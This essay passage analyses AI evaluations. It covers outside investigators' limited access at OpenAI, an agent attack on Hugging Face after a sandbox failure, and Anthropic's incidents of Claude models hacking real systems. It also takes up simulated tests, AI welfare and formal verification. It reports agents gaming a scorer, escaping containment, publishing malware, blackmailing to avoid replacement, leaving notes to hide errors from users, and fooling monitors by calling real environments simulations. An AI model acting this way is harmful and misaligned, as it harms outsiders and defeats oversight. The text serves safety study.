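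METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question, and the other six resembled ones METR had already proposed for such investigations. The agreement left out whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training produced the behaviour. It also left out OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat.

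#### What four more days added

OpenAI had planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises, then invited them back for two more two-day visits. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts of what individual agents had done and thought. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of intrusion, so they were a poor guide to how agents outside the attack behaved. For the third visit, it supplied a broader set covering nearly every agent that had used an unauthorised message board where the attack developed, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts.

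The extra days also allowed the investigators to correct a basic misunderstanding. Until the third visit, they thought "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a phase of a project. It was part of an agent's name, and usually referred to an agent that had organised much of the activity. With only the two planned days, the investigators would have based their report on less than a quarter of the transcripts and would probably have got this wrong.

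#### The model nobody could question

Instances of an internal research model made up about 95% of the agents in the attack, but the investigators could not prompt that model. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and had barred its own researchers from it too. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just helped to attack another company. But until OpenAI chose to unlock the model, nobody could run the obvious experiment of putting it in a similar situation and changing one detail at a time.

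The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves either, but they could request data, and OpenAI supplied more on several occasions. They also spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They traced a sample of 100 messages back to the agents that had sent them, and estimated from this that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. When a company chooses the records, a check like this gives readers some idea of how much could be missing.

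#### Using AI to read the evidence

Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. Even at one million tokens each, one person reading full-time would have needed more than thirty years to get through all 1,300. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI. (METR took no payment for the work.)

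These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only some of it. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while drawing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, which in one case made a malicious act sound much more innocent than it was. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents involved. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

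METR's pilot *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, had already found that AI agents had significantly worse judgement than human experts. That project also used a questionnaire for developers, and OpenAI updated its answers the following month. A questionnaire can cover many topics with little effort, but the company writes the answers. At OpenAI's offices, the investigators could compare what staff told them with the agents' messages, but only on seven questions and for events between June 26 and July 13.

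The investigators also looked for agents that had successfully deleted records of their own actions, and found none. Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out such deletions, because a successful one might have left no trace and because OpenAI reports that agents got further into its systems after July 13, outside the agreed period.

### The pledge of employee-like access

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company with some of its employees' access. Anthropic promised to admit such evaluators, and on September 12 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, according to Mowshowitz. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Altman said they would have "employee-like access".

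METR suggested in October that evaluators should ideally be able to use the same code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including the code for training models. An employee can follow an unexpected clue without asking the company to add it to a contract, and hear from a colleague that the interesting data is somewhere else.

The agreements that followed were narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI said it would give them some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and unfinished models, depending on what each assessment needed. METR was to study misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from scores for its responses. OpenAI acknowledged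 in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, got six weeks to examine the tests OpenAI uses to check for problems such as deception. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI had to approve Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant any request for more access, but Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Goodfire will study the inside of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to a technical service than to an independent check.

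Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the organisations seemed free to talk to employees at all. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

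Mowshowitz welcomed the assessments as a first step but noted that none of the four would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. That is a large omission for anyone who hoped embedded evaluators would act as inspectors. It matters less for the narrower question of whether a particular model is deceptive. Even a few weeks with unreleased models and their training records could produce evidence on that question that outsiders have never had.

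### Who controls the published report

When a company must approve an evaluator's report, readers see only what the company allows. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about the evaluation. METR states this at the top of the post, so readers can take it into account. By the earlier arithmetic for reports that outsiders can't check, a reader who thinks a company would block half of all bad findings should treat a good finding as fairly weak evidence.

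The terms for the Hugging Face investigation were better. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, but the investigators were free to describe the scope of their work and the main terms. They also stated at the start of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI did limit them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Their private report had more than a hundred, so they paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases.

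Evaluators may also soften their own reports in the hope of being invited back, which would leave a company less to redact. Wijk and colleagues admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their decisions while drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions.

For the embedded assessment, Apollo agreed that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects readers from rumours, but it gives OpenAI some control over testimony about itself. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report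 that it declined.

Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its full report. The same rule would have kept most of the Hugging Face findings from the public, because most of the agents were instances of an internal model.

Outsiders should expect some delay as well. In September, OpenAI published principles for assessors that included time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Security researchers often accept similar delays because publishing an unrepaired weakness would help attackers. A short, fixed delay does the public little harm, but an open-ended one could keep a finding secret until after the model's release.

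Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, argues in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of its scope. The article is right about what independence requires, but OpenAI's control gives much more reason to doubt a report that finds no faults than one that finds some.

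### The dispute over Apollo's access

Apollo was to send six people to work inside OpenAI for four months. Their subject is subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the systems that align and control it or its successors. They were to assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers.
2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not draw out subversion.
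3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI used them internally.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) says that a developer must be able to make all four claims with confidence before it can safely continue. Apollo has also argued that tests of a finished model can't be conclusive, because a model that wants to deceive its developers may have learned to behave well during tests. Records from earlier in training may show the behaviour before the model learned to hide it. For example, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that, during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found that the model had begun leaving notes advising its future versions to hide errors from users.

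The claims need different kinds of evidence. Apollo could test the second claim largely by running models and reading their chains of thought. It could test the fourth by planting examples of subversive reasoning and counting how many the monitors catch. Testing the third requires logs of how staff use models, including conversations that no monitor flagged, because the monitors may have missed something. Testing the first requires records of what OpenAI rewarded at every stage that shaped a model's behaviour. If Apollo saw only one stage, it could disprove the claim by finding that OpenAI rewarded subversion there, but finding nothing would not rule out an incentive from another stage.

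In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote on social media that OpenAI was not giving the access it had promised. According to Meinke, OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering one part of one model's training. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, answered that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and was trying to influence decisions during ongoing talks. Chen said that the evaluators had access to the company's largest training run to date, its transcripts, the monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae, relaying TechCrunch's reporting, notes that neither side publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused.

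The two accounts may be compatible. The part in dispute was reinforcement learning, and Chen confirmed that the run used more computing power than any the company had done before. That run could contain more transcripts than six people could study in four months and still be only one stage in training one model. The transcripts would then be plenty for finding subversion but too few to establish the first claim. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would have agreed to a specific request for records of the other stages.

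Nightingale predicted in a memo that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Nightingale is a critic of the arrangement, and the prediction assumes that the access will not improve. But it is plausible, especially for the claims that nothing happened anywhere in training or internal use. Apollo has promised to publish the questions it could not assess, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as an essential part of the agreement.

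An inconclusive report would barely change the case that OpenAI's models are safe. It would count slightly against OpenAI if people thought the company was more likely to withhold records that looked bad, although it also has ordinary commercial reasons for withholding them. The greater danger is that people will feel reassured because evaluators spent four months at OpenAI, whatever their report says.

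## Tests limited because they are dangerous or may wrong the system

When OpenAI tests how well a model can hack, it switches off some of the safeguards that protect its products. It can't measure the hacking ability of a model that refuses to attack, and it needs that measurement to decide what safeguards to add. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running with some safeguards switched off in this way.

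In the evaluation, ExploitGym, AI agents try to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment intended to keep them off the internet. The isolation failed, and by July 13 the agents had compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own test until July 20. It had missed earlier chances to intervene. Axios reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that responders traced suspicious activity to the evaluation on June 27, and that on-call staff decided the test could continue.

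A high ExploitGym score from those runs would also not have shown that the agents could do the tasks. ExploitGym's creators had suspected that a few of the tasks were impossible, and the agents came to the same conclusion. Outside investigators found that the agents had worked out how to produce the required answers without solving the tasks properly (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

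The test also created some of the danger. In some runs, OpenAI let the models reason for far longer than its products allow, without the products' safeguards. The model behind most of the attack was a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

### Anthropic's retreat from the live internet

Anthropic responded to the news by reviewing 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. In six of them, Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open, so Claude did not need to break out of the test environment. The company wrote that testing a model without its safeguards is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". It paused its cybersecurity evaluations and later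 resumed them with stronger isolation and monitoring.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes milder cases, some on US government websites. They include Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real site and working around restrictions to reach data. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while doing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic did not discover the incident for two months.

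Anthropic then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, having previously done so only for cybersecurity and some other high-risk tests. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the suspension lasts until the company confirms that its security and monitoring reliably catch such behaviour. In Anthropic's tests, new safeguards blocked all the reported cases, which is encouraging, though the company already knew what those cases looked like.

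The suspension reduced the evidence Anthropic could gather. The company dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline, although developers normally run public web search benchmarks on the live internet. It announced no change to web access in its products, so customers could still use Claude on the live web, with safeguards, while the company's own evaluators could not test it there.

### Why a safer test says less

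Suppose a developer wants to know whether an agent will damage other people's websites when a task goes wrong. The most direct test is to give the agent an impossible task and live internet access, and see what it does. That could harm the people the test is supposed to protect, so the developer instead tests the agent offline, on copies of a few websites.

The test now shows how the agent behaves on copies of websites, so to apply the result to real use, the developer must assume that the agent would behave the same way on real ones. Every shortcut in building the copies weakens that assumption, such as including fewer pages, leaving out other visitors, or having a language model write all the messages. The agent can also use these shortcuts to recognise that it is being tested. Models that recognise a test sometimes behave better and sometimes worse, so the developer doesn't know in which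 direction to correct the result.

Anthropic ran into this problem when it tried to reproduce its summer incidents safely. It built a simulated hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets, and an automated auditor tried to draw out bad behaviour. Claude Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as breaking into an outsider's system or deceiving a person, in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs. But in every harmful run, the model had described its situation as at least partly fake. Mythos 5 usually called the whole environment simulated, and in the other harmful runs it assumed the parties it met were bots or actors.

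The models were right that nobody could be hurt. If they did harm only because they knew this, the 82% is weak evidence of what Mythos 5 would do to real people. The test isn't very reassuring about that either, since Mythos 5 avoided severe harm in about 27 runs. Even if it believed in all 27 that everything was real, the upper bound on its rate of harm under that belief would be roughly 10%.

A model's statement that it is in a simulation may be an excuse for finishing its task. During the real incident, Mythos 5 had also repeatedly called its environment a simulation, and it went on to publish a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. When Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model tended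 to interpret evidence in whatever way justified finishing the task. Testers can't rely on such a model's statements about being in a simulation to separate harmless runs from worrying ones.

Anthropic suggests that training may contribute to models mistaking the real world for a test. Many of its training environments are simulations, so a model may have learned to assume that it is in one whenever it is uncertain. If this hypothesis is right, containment makes each test safer but also makes that mistake more likely.

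The rules for running a test safely also change what it measures. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), outside evaluators who test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards should confirm that each challenge has a solution, tell the model which targets are out of bounds, and end the run if a monitor sees a violation. These precautions are sensible, but many of the cases in the October report began with unclear or impossible tasks, which customers also give to agents. Ending a run at the first violation also prevents evaluators from seeing how far the agent would have gone.

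### What the partial remedies leave untested

#### Simulated services and replays

A language model can simulate the internet for a test. Anthropic used this approach to simulate the services involved in a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. It made the necessary steps easy so that the test would measure a model's willingness to attack, not its skill. None of the eight ordinary Claude models carried out the attack. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks carried it out in 38% of runs, so the simulation could at least detect the behaviour in a model that had it.

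That deliberately leaves skill untested. The simulation also supplied notes presented as other agents' work, whereas the real attack grew out of hundreds of agents reading and answering one another. A null result from one agent with prepared notes is weak evidence about how hundreds of interacting agents would behave.

Evaluators can also replay a real incident. Anthropic took the records of its own incidents, stopped them just before a harmful step, and had other models choose what to do next. This needs no live connection, and the model sees evidence from real systems. Opus 5 always declined to proceed on the Mythos 5 record but almost never declined on the record of an internal research model, so either result alone would have been badly misleading about Opus 5. The method also tests only a single step that follows another model's work, while the original runs lasted 10 to 34 hours.

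#### Staged exposure

A developer can start testing in a sealed environment and open it gradually. Before an evaluation begins, Anthropic wants its partners to have the model try to escape the sandbox under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. If a test of an unreleased model needs internet access, Anthropic and the evaluator first have to work out whether they can reliably detect and stop actions outside the permitted scope.

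The safety of staged exposure depends heavily on the monitor. When Anthropic ran an existing monitor on the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. Newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably. But staged exposure is most useful for finding behaviour that nobody has seen before, and a developer can't test a monitor on such behaviour in advance. Some risk therefore remains at every stage, including the last, release to customers.

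#### Weaker models and protected models

It is also safer to test a weaker model and extrapolate. In the simulated hacking exercise, the rate of severe harm was 21% for Opus 4.6, 22% for Opus 4.7 and 39% for Opus 4.8. Extrapolating from those figures would not have given 82% for Mythos 5, or the fall to 33% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5's rate was higher partly because its training left out some environments that teach restraint. Weaker models are probably a better guide to the next model's capabilities than to its tendencies.

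Testing the strong model with its safeguards switched on avoids extrapolation. Anthropic found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied most closely. This is useful evidence about the version customers use, but it doesn't show that the model would be safe if thieves or a company's own staff ran it without the classifiers.

### The comparison with pathogen research

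In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered bird flu viruses so they could spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters argued that the work showed health officials which mutations to watch for. Critics replied that the laboratories had created the kind of virus people feared. The American government paused funding for some such research from 2014 to 2017.

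A dangerous-capability test mostly does not create a new danger if the tester only draws out an ability the model already has. A model that can write a working attack in response to a clever prompt had that ability before anyone wrote the prompt, and would keep it if testing stopped. The bird flu viruses, by contrast, could not spread between ferrets through the air until the researchers changed them.

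Testing an AI system becomes riskier as the tester does more. A successful test may leave a working exploit or part of a weapon design in the logs. An agent with real tools can do harm during the test, as happened to Hugging Face. If a tester retrains a model on specialist material about weapons, the new version may contain knowledge the original did not, so its score partly measures what the tester added. The result still matters if attackers could get the weights and do the same retraining, but it no longer describes the model the company built.

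Training a model to misbehave is the closest parallel. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic deliberately created a hazardous model by training it on 80 real training environments that rewarded cheating or left room for it. In tests, the model attacked simulated companies, tampered with its own reward and gave advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader.

In return, it got evidence that would have been very hard to find any other way. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the same cybersecurity simulations. That is good evidence that learning to cheat in training can lead to much wider misbehaviour. The real incidents could not have shown this nearly as well, because the models involved differed in many other ways.

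The hazard was also easier to contain than a virus. Another language model simulated every tool, so there was nothing real to attack, and a company can delete the weights when the study ends. But a thief can copy weights perfectly, and a published training method may let other people repeat the experiment with worse intentions. The case for such a study seems strong when the starting model is no more capable than those already on sale and all its tools are simulated, but it is much weaker for a company's most capable unreleased hacking model with a live connection.

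### A ban on building the system

The most drastic way to avoid dangerous tests is to ban the systems that would need them. On September 3, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that the announcement referred to the Hugging Face attack. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office.

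Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists no exception for testing. The ban covers developing a superintelligent system as well as deploying one. It applies to every "person or entity", and individuals who break it face up to 20 years in prison. Since a system must be developed before anyone can test it, the ban as summarised would in practice rule out tests of superintelligent systems.

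Tests of less capable systems would continue, and the bill would depend on them. A new federal agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage for dangerous capabilities, and supervise the removal of those it found and the destruction of any superintelligence. The summary does not mention whether officials could study such a system before destroying it.

The definition could make developers nervous about testing systems that come close to meeting it. It covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and any that someone could easily modify to do so. A thorough evaluator would try such modifications, and if one worked, it would show that the developer's model was already illegal. British developers of image models face a similar problem. A law could reduce the problem by protecting developers who promptly report what they find.

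Supporters of a ban can reasonably reply to the complaint about lost evidence that a system nobody builds doesn't need testing. Opponents of restrictions argue that people shouldn't be confident in a system's safety without adequate evidence, but a ban doesn't require that confidence. For superintelligence, testing may also be the most dangerous stage. If models can get out of a sandbox today, there might be no safe way to test a far more capable system.

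The reply works only as far as people obey the ban. The public would need reason to believe that no company or foreign government was secretly building such a system, and a ban alone can't provide that. It would also be hard to find out if the ban was unnecessary, because the most direct evidence would come from the prohibited systems. A 2025 Senate bill took the opposite approach, calling for a secure federal testing programme so that Congress can base its decisions on "empirical testing" (bill text on congress.wiki).

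### Deceiving a system that might be harmed

In 2025 Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company and let it read emails revealing that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Fortune (2025) reports that in most versions of the scenario, the model threatened to expose the affair if the replacement went ahead. Anthropic learned something important about its model from this test, but it would be fairly cruel to do the same to a person.

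In *Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?* (2025), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims write that safety researchers confine AI systems, deceive them, watch them constantly, alter them and shut them down. Doing these things to a human, or to another being whose interests matter morally, would need a strong justification. Some AI systems may soon be such beings, and nobody has a reliable way to tell. They conclude that the tension between AI safety and AI welfare is moderately strong and deserves more attention, but not that safety work should stop.

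The objection assumes only that there is a realistic chance that some system can suffer, and that people should take some care when there is such a chance. It doesn't require believing that present models can suffer. The concern is more pressing because evaluators may put a model through the same scenario 10,000 times. If one run would distress a system that can suffer, the others probably would too, so the wrong could be repeated thousands of times, even if the chance of it is small.

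People who put safety first can answer that a model's distress in a test may be only an imitation, because models learn from human writing, in which people facing replacement often plead or threaten. Harm to people, by contrast, would clearly matter. If a model would blackmail somebody to stay in use, its developer needs to know before giving it access to real email. The developer has no obvious honest way to find out, since a model that knows about the test may behave differently. Even someone who gives the model's interests some weight could accept a brief deception to prevent serious harm to many people.

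This is a good defence of the tests that matter most, but a poor one of a distressing scenario that answers no new question, or of 10,000 runs when 500 would do. Ethics committees already make this distinction in research on humans and animals. They allow deception in psychology experiments if the question is worth it and no honest method would answer it, and they expect animal researchers to use as few animals and cause as little suffering as they can. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and others, 2024) recommends that AI companies adapt such oversight to their own work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 includes a welfare assessment alongside the safety tests.

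A developer could tell its models that some situations will be tests, without saying which. Volunteers in some experiments similarly agree beforehand that the researchers may mislead them. The warning would remove some of the deception, but it might also make models more suspicious of every situation. It is also unclear how much a model's agreement means when its developer trained it to be agreeable.

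Some constraints would make tests safer as well as kinder to the system. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was working on a hacking exercise when its target went offline. Anthropic found that the model tried to abandon the task, failed, and tried seven more times later in the run. The model also broke into systems belonging to outsiders. A working way to quit might have prevented those break-ins, regardless of what the model experienced. Evaluators would lose some evidence about how an agent behaves when it can't quit, but they could still study that in a simulation.

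After the summer incidents, Anthropic advised evaluators to instruct a model not to use the internet rather than claim that it has no access. If someone has left the connection open, the evaluators have still told the model nothing false, and a model that obeys does no harm through it.

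## Analysis of design as a substitute for testing

An engineer can calculate whether a bridge will carry a 40-tonne lorry before anyone drives one across it. If AI developers could calculate whether their systems are safe in the same way, losing a test would matter much less, and premise 4, the claim that nothing else makes up for the loss, would be false. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) uses bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory has since cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. That theory also depends on tests, but they are mostly tests of steel and concrete, which are cheap and endanger nobody.

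### What a formal proof covers

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification, which states exactly what the system must or must not do. The proof needs a mathematical model of the system and of any surroundings the specification mentions. It covers every input in a stated range, including inputs that nobody has tested.

Suppose a tiny neural network sets the speed of a cooling fan from two temperature readings, x inside a cabinet and y outside it, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The network has two hidden units:

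- a = max(0, x − y)
- b = max(0, y − x)

The fan speed is a + b. The motor burns out above 1.5, so the specification is that the speed stays at or below 1.5 for all readings a and b between 0 and 1.

A tester could try 520 random pairs of readings, see no failure, and conclude that fewer than about 0.57% of such pairs cause one. A verifier works with whole ranges. Since x − y must lie between −1 and 1, a and b each lie between 0 and 1, so the speed is at most 2. This bound is too loose to prove the specification because it allows for both units reaching 1 at once, which can't happen. The verifier therefore splits the problem into cases. If x is at least as large as y, then b is 0 and the speed is x − y, which is at most 1. If y is larger, then a is 0 and the speed is y − x, which is also at most 1. These cases cover all of the infinitely many pairs, so the specification holds for every pair.

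OpenAI writes that it can't put a model in every possible environment and so relies on proxies. A proof that a network meets a specification covers every input in its range, so proxies aren't needed there. It also avoids the problem of evaluation awareness, because a network that behaved well only on inputs that looked like tests would not meet the specification.

The fan can still fail. A broken sensor could send 2 while the other sends 0, which would push the speed to 2. A sensor could report 0.5 while the cabinet is on fire. The motor might burn out at a speed of 0.9 in a dusty room, or the proof might not account for how the computer rounds numbers. A network that never turned the fan on would also meet the specification, which doesn't require the fan to cool the cabinet.

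#### From two units to billions of weights

Each hidden unit in the fan network is either on or off, so a network with n hidden units has up to 2ⁿ cases. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford verified properties of experimental networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Each network had 300 units, which allows more cases than there are atoms in the observable universe, but their software could rule out most cases without examining each one. For most of the networks, they proved that if another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, the network would not tell the pilot there was no conflict.

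Later tools can handle much larger networks, especially image classifiers. The usual specification for these classifiers is that no sufficiently small change to a given picture will change its label. Meeting this specification helps against some attacks, but it doesn't show that the original label was right, and it covers only pictures very similar to the ones somebody chose.

A chatbot is harder to verify because it is large and accepts almost any text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of ten fragments. A verifier that could cover them all would still need an exact definition of a harmful answer.

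### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

Whether an answer is harmful often depends on what happens after someone reads it. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want guarantees about outcomes as well as outputs. They call their approach guaranteed safe AI, and it has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which of those effects are acceptable.
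- A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or an upper bound on the probability that it does not.

The world model could be anything from an opaque simulator learned from data to equations that follow provably from the laws of physics. Models of cause and effect that an AI system writes and human experts check fall in between. Specifications vary as widely. An engineer can write one by hand for a narrow property, such as a robot never hitting a wall, but nobody knows how to write one that captures everything people want.

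The AI system can remain as opaque as today's models, because the verifier can check what the system produces instead. If an AI system designs a controller for a power station, for example, the verifier can check the controller before anyone installs it.

People are hard to predict, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model could include a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the specification would have to hold for all of them. A self-driving car, for example, might have to be safe no matter where a nearby pedestrian steps in the next second. The guarantee would not depend on guessing the pedestrian's intentions, but the car might have to drive very slowly past every bus stop.

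#### How errors in the world model add up

A proof is only as reliable as the model it is about. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system meets its specification in the model for n steps, the system should meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in 1,000, this lower bound is 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. To guarantee 99% over 1,000 steps, the developer needs an error rate of about one in 100,000.

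By the rule of three, showing an error rate that low takes about 300,000 independent predictions without a mistake. So the proposal still requires testing, but it moves much of it from the AI system to the world model. Engineers can often test a model of traffic or of a chemical plant with the AI system switched off, so few of the restrictions on AI testing would hinder them.

The weakness, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, is that a powerful AI system may itself create unprecedented situations. A good record of predictions in ordinary conditions is less reassuring in those situations.

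### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

Engineers already use formal verification for machines that operate in the physical world, but they prove much less than the proposal aims for. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, NASA engineers used formal verification to check the design of the computer that guided the landing. The proof covered how the digital design responds to every permitted input, but not the wind, the parachute or a faulty transistor. Proofs about self-driving cars are limited in a similar way, because the cars' sensors are noisy and equations don't accurately describe how other drivers behave.

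Biology is harder still. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest limiting what a DNA synthesis machine will make, so that the risk of harmful use stays below a cautious bound. For an unfamiliar sequence, this would require predicting what the sequence could do in a human body. In 2022 researchers in Illinois simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says such proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and notes that scientists don't know the function of about 40% of human RNA.

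The proposal's defenders could accept a less precise rule. A machine could refuse any sequence that closely resembles a known pathogen, and a verifier could check that rule without simulating people. The rule would block some legitimate research and miss a truly new pathogen, but it would be better than no rule. Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every strategy for safe AI depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but they could still be false.

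Proponents of design analysis also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated plans that threaten humanity, the world must be predictable enough for someone to model it accurately. But an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a verifier has to bound the effects of every plan the system might choose. An attacker can also fail often. Someone who designs a deadly virus at the twentieth attempt is still very dangerous, but a verifier with that success rate is useless because it has to be right nearly every time.

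A proof about a chatbot reassures a customer only if the company is running the version the proof covers, which the customer can't check over the internet. An inspector with access to the company's computers might be able to. Proofs would therefore reduce how much the public has to take on trust, but someone would still need access to check the version.

### Proofs have become much cheaper

Proving properties of software used to take a lot of skilled work. In 2009 a team in Australia finished verifying the about 8,700 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system. The proof took roughly 20 person-years. Hardly anyone would put that much work into verifying an ordinary program, let alone keep updating the proof as the program changed.

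AI has greatly weakened this objection. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a small program checks every step. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines. Readers don't have to trust Claude's reasoning, because the checker would reject an invalid step no matter who wrote it.

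Mathematicians have agreed for over a century on what the Riemann hypothesis states, which makes it a clear target for proof. Nobody has written a comparably precise statement of "this chatbot never gives harmful advice". Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring that a chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, which would avoid having to model the consequences. Even with a better prover, verifying this would require a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs, and people would still disagree about what counts as harm.

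Mistakes in specifications can be easy to miss, even for simple programs. Suppose a programmer asks for code that sorts a list but specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a proof checker will accept a proof that it does. The programmer should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. AI models often find such gaps when training rewards them for passing a check, so careful specifications become more important as proofs become easier to produce.

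#### Results on AI-written programs

Language models can already write many programs together with proofs that they are correct. In 2025 Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave models thousands of formal specifications to satisfy. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, but on only 27% of those in Lean. Models have improved a lot since then, so the best ones can probably do much better now.

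Researchers have also tried to turn a trained network into a program that they can verify. *Provably Safe AI*, another FAR.AI talk, describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool extracted the network's algorithm and wrote it as Python code. The researchers then translated the code into Dafny and proved that it adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. The proof applies only to the extracted program, so a developer would have to run that program in place of the network or separately prove that the two always agree. This is easy for addition but would be much harder for a chatbot, because nobody can yet write out a chatbot's abilities as a program of manageable size.

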